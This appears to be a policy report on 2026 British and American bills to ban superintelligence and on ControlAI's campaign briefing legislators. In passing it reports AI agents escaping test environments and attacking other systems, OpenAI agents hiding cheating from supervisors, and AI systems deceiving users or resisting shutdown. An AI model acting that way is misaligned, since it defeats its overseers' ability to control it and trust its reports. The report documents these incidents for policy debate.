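The amendment would have put a definition of superintelligence into law, possibly for the first time anywhere, but it would not have stopped anyone from developing it. The definition covered systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Later bills could then have built on that definition.

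Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected a kill switch. It argues that a kill switch could work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. That is true of a system with copies in several countries, but a British minister could still cut off whatever was running in Britain. In July, Sobel asked the House of Lords to take up the amendment in the autumn.

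### What the bill would do

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which let him speak to a busy chamber but gave the bill very little chance of becoming law. AI agents had escaped test environments over the summer, and the chair of the Commons science committee had already written to Narayan about this (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ControlAI had drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). Sobel presented it as a matter of sovereignty. He compared a superintelligent system to a rogue power stationed inside British data centres, and told MPs that "we need to take back control" (Out-Law). This was an unusual phrase for a Labour MP to use, because it was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

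Under ControlAI's draft, a system counts as superintelligent if it could defeat or get around the state's authorities and thereby seriously damage national security, even if it has never done so and nobody intended it to. The draft sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so a company could not escape the law by reaching the same abilities with a smaller model.

Tests can reveal such abilities only after someone has built the system, so the draft also covers three kinds of "precursor", things that bring superintelligence closer.

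| Precursor | What it includes | What the draft would do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, plus anything ministers add later | Make designated suppliers record who gets it, how much and for what purpose, and make all suppliers report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or similar technology, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take precautions against material improvement, such as filtering training data |
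| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Ban it, with the same penalties as developing superintelligence |

An individual who developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the destruction of the system and the data behind it.

Under the draft's rules on skills, developers who failed to take the required precautions would face a fine. But the draft also treats work designed to materially improve one of these skills as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a life sentence, and good intentions are no defence. A security company that trained an AI to break into networks unaided, so that its clients could fix the weaknesses, might commit the most serious offence in the draft. Supporters can reply that a system able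 to do this is dangerous whoever trains it, while opponents can reply that British companies would lose a defensive tool that attackers abroad would keep. Ministers would have to settle some of this in regulations, after publishing their reasons for considering the precautions adequate and no stricter than necessary.

The offences would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in Britain, and both the people who directed that work and those who carried it out could be guilty. An American company training a model entirely in the United States would be unaffected. To address this gap, the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year, and report annually to Parliament. A court could check whether ministers had held the meetings, but British law cannot make other countries agree to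 a ban.

The draft would put the Home Secretary in charge, rather than the technology minister. The Home Office works with the police and the security service and has less reason to care about investment in AI. Baumgartner and Jones found that American critics of nuclear power gained influence when the issue moved to new institutions, and the draft would make a similar move by law.

### How many support a ban?

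The government refused to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Three days later, on 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to change his mind. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians. The signatories also wanted Burnham to pursue an international agreement in 2027, while Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies.

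The letter gives the best available count of parliamentarians who want a ban, because its signatories call for support for a particular bill. The earlier statement has more signatories but is a poor guide to that number. By ControlAI's figures, 125 people had signed the statement by early May 2026, but 32 of them sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which cannot vote on a bill at Westminster. The other 93 were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7 percent of MPs had signed.

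| Date | Position | Supporters | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Statement for binding regulation | More than 100 | About 1,700 members of Westminster and the devolved legislatures |
| March 2026 | Emergency shutdown amendment | More than 10 | 650 MPs |
| May 2026 | Statement for binding regulation | 93 | About 1,450 MPs and peers |
| May 2026 | Statement for binding regulation | 32 | 279 members of the devolved legislatures |
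| September 2026 | Letter backing the bill to ban superintelligence | More than 70 | About 1,450 MPs and peers |

About 5 percent of MPs and peers had signed the letter calling for a ban, compared with a little over 6 percent for binding regulation. The gap is smaller than one might expect, since a ban is a much bigger demand. But the two lists were four months apart, with a summer of alarming incidents in between, and may not contain the same people. Signing also carries less risk for peers, who never face voters, than for MPs.

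Some of the politicians most alarmed that month still did not call for a ban on superintelligence. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence and specified that he did not mean "a ban on innovation", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, asked for an AI bill with a single regulator, tougher duties for riskier systems and a ban on uses of AI incompatible with human rights. Sobel chairs the committee, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. In one week he had put his name to a ban on superintelligence and to a report that would regulate AI according to risk. The two are compatible, but a cross-party committee can agree on the second much more easily.

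### What happened in November

The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for Friday 13 November. According to Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support. It is unclear whether MPs reached it that day, and it had not become law by early December.

On 18 November the Commons business committee called for a regulator with the power to pause or ban AI models. Such a regulator could stop a particular model without Parliament voting for a general ban, and MPs who disagree about superintelligence could support it. The same day, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced that Lake would bring the subject back to the Commons. Whether it was the first such debate depends on whether one counts the Westminster Hall debate of the previous December, in which Lake had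 asked for a prohibition.

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other select committees. He read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts were highly uncertain but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham said the world was at a "tipping point" and revealed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also admitted that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had done so.

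Burnham wanted countries to agree on four guardrails:

- People stay in control of AI systems, and can identify problems and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how well developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

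He plans to put these into a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes G20 leaders will sign at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and that the AI Security Institute will propose international technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. A committee under the prime minister can settle disputes between departments that a technology minister would probably lose, so the committee may matter more for future legislation than anything in the compact.

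The signatories of the September letter had asked for a ban and for an international effort through the G20. Burnham took up the G20 effort but changed its purpose, since a company could respect all four of his guardrails and still develop superintelligence. The first guardrail might prevent this, depending on how governments interpret it. Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development and thinks recursive self-improvement has come much closer in recent months, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI's draft would ban automated AI research when the AI shapes the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A strict version of Burnham's guardrail would rule out much of the same work, while a loose one would require only that an engineer could step in if something went wrong. Either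 version would need the United States to agree, and its president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

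## How did a proposed ban reach the United States Congress?

On 3 September 2026, five days before Sobel introduced his bill in the Commons, Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would try to ban superintelligence in the United States. He was the first prominent American politician to call for a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Sanders started with the ban and then looked for colleagues to join him, whereas the British campaigners had begun with a milder statement.

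He had already tried to restrain the industry in other ways. In March he proposed the data centre moratorium, and in June he introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the money into a public investment fund. Meanwhile, Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was asking for hearings with the heads of AI companies, a request that more than a dozen House Democrats joined, according to his office.

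In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their own models. Sanders's office cited all three companies as evidence that Congress had to act, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The office also said that major AI companies had promised to pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, and accused them of doing nothing to keep that promise.

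Sanders hosted a briefing for colleagues in mid-September, before the bill's text was public. He and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

### What the bill would do

The central provision forbids anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. It has no end date, though a later Congress could repeal it. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor advanced systems and oversee both the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

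The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need

10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days, to reach the threshold. Officials can count operations before anyone knows what a system can do, which is the main attraction of such a rule. The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed number would gradually let through more capable systems.

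The pause would start immediately and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Nobody can say how long that would take. The president would choose the department's head and Congress would have to fund it, so a government that disliked the pause could end it by rushing out weak rules. Neglecting the department would prolong the pause, perhaps unintentionally.

Development could then resume under supervision. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a company would submit its plans to the department before building an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would also need a charter from the department, much as a bank needs a charter to operate.

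People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies that broke it would be taken to court and permanently dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, but the American pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to this. In an interview in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he replied that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones and the United States can tighten export controls. That could work only while Chinese developers depend on American technology.

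### Which systems the ban would cover

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the legislation and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The 23 September release, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

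| System | Summary of 3 September | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people at many kinds of work but surpasses them at few | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Surpasses people at programming and mathematics but little else | Depends on what counts as a broad range | Probably not covered |
| Falls short of human performance, but someone could easily modify it to match people at many tasks | Covered | Not mentioned in the sponsors' release |
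| Surpasses people in most fields | Covered | Covered |
| Is poor at most things but could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Covered | Covered |

In the second summary, the sponsors also cut "undermining" from the part about disempowerment, which had included "overthrowing or undermining" the American government. Many things could undermine a government, including a system that writes persuasive propaganda, so the broader wording was easy to criticize.

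Neither summary specifies which humans a system would have to surpass. A system could qualify years earlier if it had to surpass only an average adult rather than the best specialist in each field. The Future of Life Institute's statement doesn't have this problem because it refers to all humans.

The narrower definition may matter less than it seems, because the bill would also ban systems that are not superintelligent but have a "precursor" trait. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, even if a company used it only internally. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include helping people design nuclear,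 chemical or biological weapons, hacking past restrictions, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. It quotes the sponsors' statement in their release that existing models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating from the people supervising them, which looks much like deceiving humans. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a manager who suspected that a model had one of these traits and continued anyway could be at risk of prosecution.

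The sponsors may not see this as a flaw. Casar said in the release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, giving as examples developing biochemical weapons and building new AI in place of humans. But he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs it might bring. Both are possible only if developers can remove the forbidden abilities from a general-purpose model without badly damaging its other abilities. That may be feasible for weapons design, but it is harder for AI research, which is largely programming, one of the main things customers pay for.

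ControlAI's British draft regulates automated research differently from skills such as hacking, while Reason interprets the American bill as applying the same prohibition to every trait on its list.

### Who supports the bill, and who stopped short

Casar told NPR on 14 September that the bill was already getting "significant amounts of support". He answered the first question about his colleagues by citing an opinion poll, so the interviewer asked again, but he did not name any of them. Roll Call's account of the bill's introduction and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mention no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar. Casar may well have had encouraging conversations, but colleagues can encourage him in private without committing to support the bill.

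Several current employees of leading AI companies were among the bill's first public supporters, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. Scholz supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to a long moratorium than to the bill's permanent ban. The environmental group Food & Water Watch is also collecting signatures for a petition, *Congress*, that asks members for both the ban and the pause.

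Other people who take the danger seriously would not go as far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But on the day Sanders announced the bill, Marcus (2026) opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* because the ban would be permanent and the United States would be acting alone. He was responding to the first summary, so the narrower definition might answer some of his concerns, but it does not address those two.

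Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on an enforceable deal that both sides could verify. People like Marcus and Steinhauser matter a good deal to a campaign that hopes to grow. They already accept most of the argument about risk, so persuading them would require a different bill, probably with a way for the ban to end, rather than more evidence of danger.

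Two potential Democratic candidates for president in 2028 were also choosing weaker measures. In the same week, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had just ordered his state to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Sanders wanted the subject in the midterm campaign as well. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026).

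### An alliance of left and right, mostly outside Congress

On 15 September, a week before he introduced the bill, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on AI legislation. Republicans also attended, including Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump. Sanders and Bannon had already united in opposing data centres. Axios concluded that opinion on superintelligence does not divide neatly between left and right.

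The left is also split. Some critics of the industry think talk of an apocalypse advertises AI products by making them sound more powerful than they are. They would rather deal with the effects AI already has on people, and might support a moratorium on data centres but have no interest in a ban on superintelligence.

Bannon can give Republican legislators some political cover, because a warning that comes from both him and Sanders is hard to dismiss as a left-wing cause. In Granovetter's terms, he might lower some Republicans' thresholds. But he has no vote in Congress, and people who share a platform can disagree about policy. Someone who fears the power of technology companies might still refuse to create a Cabinet department with authority over every advanced AI system, which is a large part of what Sanders and Casar propose.

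### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have so far worked together on measures short of a halt. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

The most developed example in the Senate is S. 2938, a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and hand over details of a system's training and design, and they could not release a system without complying. The text published by the U.S. Senate sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. A full year of violations at the minimum rate would total $365 million, which the largest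 companies could probably afford.

The bill also covers superintelligence. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would have to assess systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains and might modify themselves to escape control. Nearly the same wording caused problems for Sanders and Casar, but it causes fewer in a testing bill. Testing a system that turns out to be harmless takes some of the developer's time, whereas banning it would destroy a legitimate product and might send someone to prison.

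Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Its title suggests that, like Sobel's amendment in Britain, it would provide for an emergency shutdown but leave companies free to build superintelligence.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. In June, they had circulated a draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), whose first part covers the governance of frontier AI, the industry's term for the most advanced models. H.R. 9925, a bipartisan bill that is probably theirs, followed on 23 July. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* gives the bill's purpose as federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

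A strict regulator with power over development, much like the one the Commons business committee proposed, might stop a particular project. Legislators who disagree about superintelligence could therefore all vote for a bill creating such a regulator, so a vote for the bill is not necessarily a vote for a halt.

In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The members cited AI agents that had escaped controlled environments, the same kind of incident that Sanders used to argue for a ban. The incidents evidently persuaded members of both parties that Congress should act, but didn't bring them closer to agreeing on how.

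### What changes when Democrats control Congress

Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 were still in committee after the election. Both bills and any co-sponsorships expire with the old Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce new bills. They could, for example, define recursive self-improvement or rewrite the list of precursors.

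The main gain for supporters is control of the committees. Democratic chairs will decide which bills get a hearing or a vote, and they can summon the heads of AI companies, whom Casar and his colleagues could only ask to appear in the summer. Casar sits on the House oversight committee, which mainly conducts investigations. Ro Khanna, who joined that request, is the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and could chair it if the House renews it. He wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, a more modest aim than a worldwide ban.

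Sanders and Casar said in September that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. After the election Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, repeated the call for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. But the new Speaker and the Senate majority leader will decide what reaches the floor, and they have to consider the whole party, including members who might balk at 20-year prison sentences.

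Casar has since suggested a smaller first step. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The day before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to restrict recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the situation, and thought some Republicans might support it. This would be a pause rather than a ban, because the restriction would end once people had that control.

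A skinny bill would avoid the fight over a new department and the difficulty of defining superintelligence. It would still have to distinguish a programmer who uses AI to write code from an AI that runs the research. Sanders and Casar's bill offers little help, since it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, according to Reason. ControlAI's draft offers a possible test, which is whether a person approves each important stage. Companies would probably fight a skinny bill as hard as the full one, because it covers work they are already doing and expect to gain from.

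Even a united Democratic Party could not enact either bill alone, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", although he was using the word for AI in general. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans oppose him, a halt cannot become law as a separate bill before the next president takes office in January 2029. Democrats could attach a short pause to a spending bill that he needs, but doing so would risk a government shutdown.

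The veto does not prevent hearings or a House vote. A vote would be a better test of support than a list of co-sponsors, because every member present would have to take a side. But members who expect a veto can please worried voters by supporting a halt without facing its consequences, and some might vote differently if they thought the bill would become law.

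## What happens when a legislator is briefed on the risk?

Before legislators can take a side on a halt, someone has to explain superintelligence to them. In Britain that has often been Leticia García Martínez, an economist by training who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians. She and her colleagues started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, so they wrote to members they had never met and kept writing until they got an answer. By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, she writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Members attended 126 of these, and only their staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42 percent of the total, peers 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent.

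*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for small jobs such as help with a speech. Few had anyone in the office to ask about it. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Many members were glad to have 45 minutes to ask basic questions. Several said technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

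García Martínez then asked them to sign ControlAI's statement, which opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. By May 2025, about one in three had agreed. Members rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasn't useful, so she paid more attention to signatures and introductions to colleagues than to compliments.

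### What persuaded members

García Martínez found that she could not make the case on her own authority. When she said that AI might cause human extinction, members asked her how, and she had to defend a strange-sounding claim to people who didn't know her. She had more success when she showed them a one-sentence warning about extinction from 2023 and let them read who had signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members then wanted to know why people who build AI would sign the warning, and she could explain how AI works.

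Many of the legislators were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. García Martínez summed this up as "AI is grown, not built". She wanted phrases that members could repeat, because a member who signs has to explain the decision to voters and colleagues in their own words.

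She also compared AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it. Anyone who rejects the comparison has to argue either that those rules are too strict or that AI is a different kind of thing. But the comparison supports licensing more directly than a ban, because regulators approve bridges and drugs that pass. Supporters of a halt can reply that nobody knows how to show that a superintelligent system is safe, so requiring proof of safety would stop its development for now.

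Some members accepted all this and still did nothing. One interrupted García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Someone who hears about a poor bus service can write to the bus company, but a backbencher has no obvious way to affect superintelligence. After that, she brought up next steps earlier in her meetings.

She had expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently, but party made less difference to how a meeting went than personal background, such as a degree in computer science, past work on environmental problems that need international cooperation, or a child working in technology.

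### The doubts that kept coming up

Some members suspected that AI companies were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public. This is a good answer to the charge of self-interest, though the people giving the warnings could still be mistaken.

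Others had tried a chatbot and were unimpressed. A staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She found that real examples of worrying behaviour helped a little. This doubt is the most likely to fade without campaigning, as people use better systems.

One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any project that was too dangerous. García Martínez would ask people who believed this whether boards always prevent harm, and most conceded they do not. Some also assumed that only a conscious or evil AI could scheme against anyone. She explained that an AI only needs to work out that its developer's plan is not the best way to reach its goal.

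Defeatism was the hardest doubt to answer. Some members asked how governments could control something this powerful if they cannot even get videos of suicides removed from the internet. She replied that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act beforehand. That explains why a halt would have to come early, but not how a state that struggles to enforce modest rules on social media would enforce a much bigger rule like a halt.

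### How much a signature proves

The share of members who signed after a briefing has risen since May 2025. Andrea Miotti (2026) put it at about one in two in ControlAI's summary of results up to January 2026. The pitch may have improved, and later members could see that colleagues had already signed. But some of the increase may have come just from members briefed in spring 2025 having months to decide.

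Both figures come from the campaign and describe people who had agreed to a meeting. ControlAI says it wrote to every British lawmaker, but García Martínez's 126 briefings with members reached only about 7 percent of the roughly 1,700 people in Westminster and the devolved legislatures. Those members were presumably more curious or more worried than the rest. If ControlAI could brief everyone else, probably fewer than half of them would sign.

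Supporters of the statement also want different things. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, leads the campaign in Parliament. She told Ahmed that success would mean heavy investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails, but she did not list a ban. John McDonnell and Zac Goldsmith, who signed the statement, went further and later signed the September letter in favour of Sobel's bill, as Stan reports. For some members, then, the first signature led to a larger commitment, although the vote that would test it has not happened.

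To test whether briefings change what legislators do, the American political scientist Adam Zelizer randomly chose which members of a state legislature received them. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) found that members became more likely to co-sponsor a bill after a briefing on it. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) drew on two such experiments and found that members also took cues from their colleagues, as the threshold model assumes. But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer later reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* that lobbying had no detectable effect in any of four experiments in two state legislatures.

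These experiments dealt with ordinary state bills. A briefing on superintelligence might have more effect, because many members have no opinion yet, or less, because the request is much larger. ControlAI plans to work in every G7 country, and it could test this by inviting a random half of the members to a briefing in the next legislature it approaches.

### Did support spread faster and faster?

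García Martínez says the message is spreading through Parliament "faster and faster". In her account, the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because none of them could point to a colleague who had already signed. Support then grew steadily until it reached 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and each new signature took less effort.

ControlAI has published enough totals to check this roughly. A third of 70 members puts the May 2025 total at about 23. ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter on 11 November, less than a week after announcing 85. The total passed 100 in the week of 11 December, when Miotti told The Epoch Times that more were "joining every week" (report carried by California Insider). It had reached 125 by 5 May 2026.

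| Period | New supporters | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to mid-May 2025 | About 23 | 4 |
| Mid-May to early November 2025 | About 62 | 11 |
| Early November to 11 December 2025 | About 15 | 12 |
| 11 December 2025 to 5 May 2026 | About 25 | 5 |
| 5 May to 30 July 2026 | Few, if any | Probably under 2 |

Support accelerated during 2025, but it had probably begun to slow by the time García Martínez described it as accelerating. The campaign gained about eight supporters a month over the first year and about five a month over the next five months. At the end of July, Ahmed still gave the total as more than 125. ControlAI's homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, gave the same total after a newer Canadian campaign had passed 30 supporters. Both totals are rounded, so they could leave out a few new supporters.

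Some evidence suggests that members influenced each other in 2025. After May, García Martínez's first briefings fell from roughly twelve a month to six or seven, yet signatures came in faster. The campaign had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026, and 48.5 percent of the members who did not already support it signed after one. By a rough calculation, meetings therefore account for at most about 80 of the 125 signatures, so at least 45 or so people signed without a meeting or before theirs began. Constituents' emails produced only five to ten of those signatures. Some of the other people presumably signed because a colleague had, though ControlAI's own emails may also have been enough to persuade them.

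The simplest explanation for the slowdown is that ControlAI turned to other work. García Martínez alone had held more than 150 meetings by February, and the whole campaign had held only a little over 160 by May, so it cannot have held many that spring. By then the staff were helping with the emergency shutdown amendment, and Miotti had said that 2026 would be the year to turn support into policy and expand abroad. Scotland and Wales also held elections on 7 May, which left members of their parliaments little time for anything else. Most of the people who were easy to persuade may also have signed already.

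If support grew more slowly because there were fewer briefings, the campaign could start briefing again. But support that spreads by itself should keep growing when the briefings stop, so the slowdown would suggest that support still depended on them. In Granovetter's terms, ControlAI may have recruited most members with low thresholds without reaching the level of support at which the rest follow.

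### Was this unusually fast?

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. They acknowledge an obvious potential conflict of interest, because ControlAI staff helped found the group and ControlAI commented on their draft. They also recommend that people who worry about extinction from AI give ControlAI more money.

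| Campaign | What its supporters did | Total | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Zero Hour | Backed the Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a Commons motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |
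| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group with broad green principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | About 50 | About 3 years |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on international development | More than 375 | 40 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed a pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months |
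| Greenpeace | Pledged to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | About 12 months |

The last two rows give almost no evidence of how quickly a campaign can win over parliamentarians, because they count councillors and members of the public. Results UK is not much better as evidence, since joining a parliamentary group commits a member to very little.

The People's Pledge and Zero Hour are fairer comparisons, and ControlAI looks less exceptional beside them if only MPs are counted. The figure of about 94 supporters a year for ControlAI includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. Only about 46 of its 125 supporters were MPs, which works out at 35 a year. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in a year, and Zero Hour has averaged 35 a year for a specific bill.

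ControlAI had a harder start than the People's Pledge or Zero Hour. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and polls already showed majority support for a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net zero target. lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator who was on any public statement about extinction from AI when ControlAI started. He was Ted Lieu, the congressman who later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Only about three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees briefed British politicians.

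The comparison covers only well-known and relatively successful campaigns. This makes it a high standard for ControlAI, but it also means the comparison can't show how often campaigns start quickly and then achieve nothing. The Big Ask suggests that other things may matter more than the number of signatures. MPs risked little by signing its motion, yet the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the bill became law in 2008. Around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign's coalition.

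### Briefings in Washington and Ottawa

Congressional staff were open to discussing AI risk well before any member proposed a ban. In May and June 2023, a policy researcher at the Center for AI Safety who writes as Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings with them. Orpheus described the meetings in a dialogue with hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Orpheus had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but many found the danger plausible and some were already worried about it.

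Very few planned to do anything about the risk. Many were glad someone else was working on it and went back to their other work. About a tenth of the offices were considering legislation, and Orpheus met roughly four people who cared a great deal and were well placed to help. Staff often asked for a draft bill, which Orpheus did not have and later wished it had. The British member who did not know what to do after a briefing had a similar complaint.

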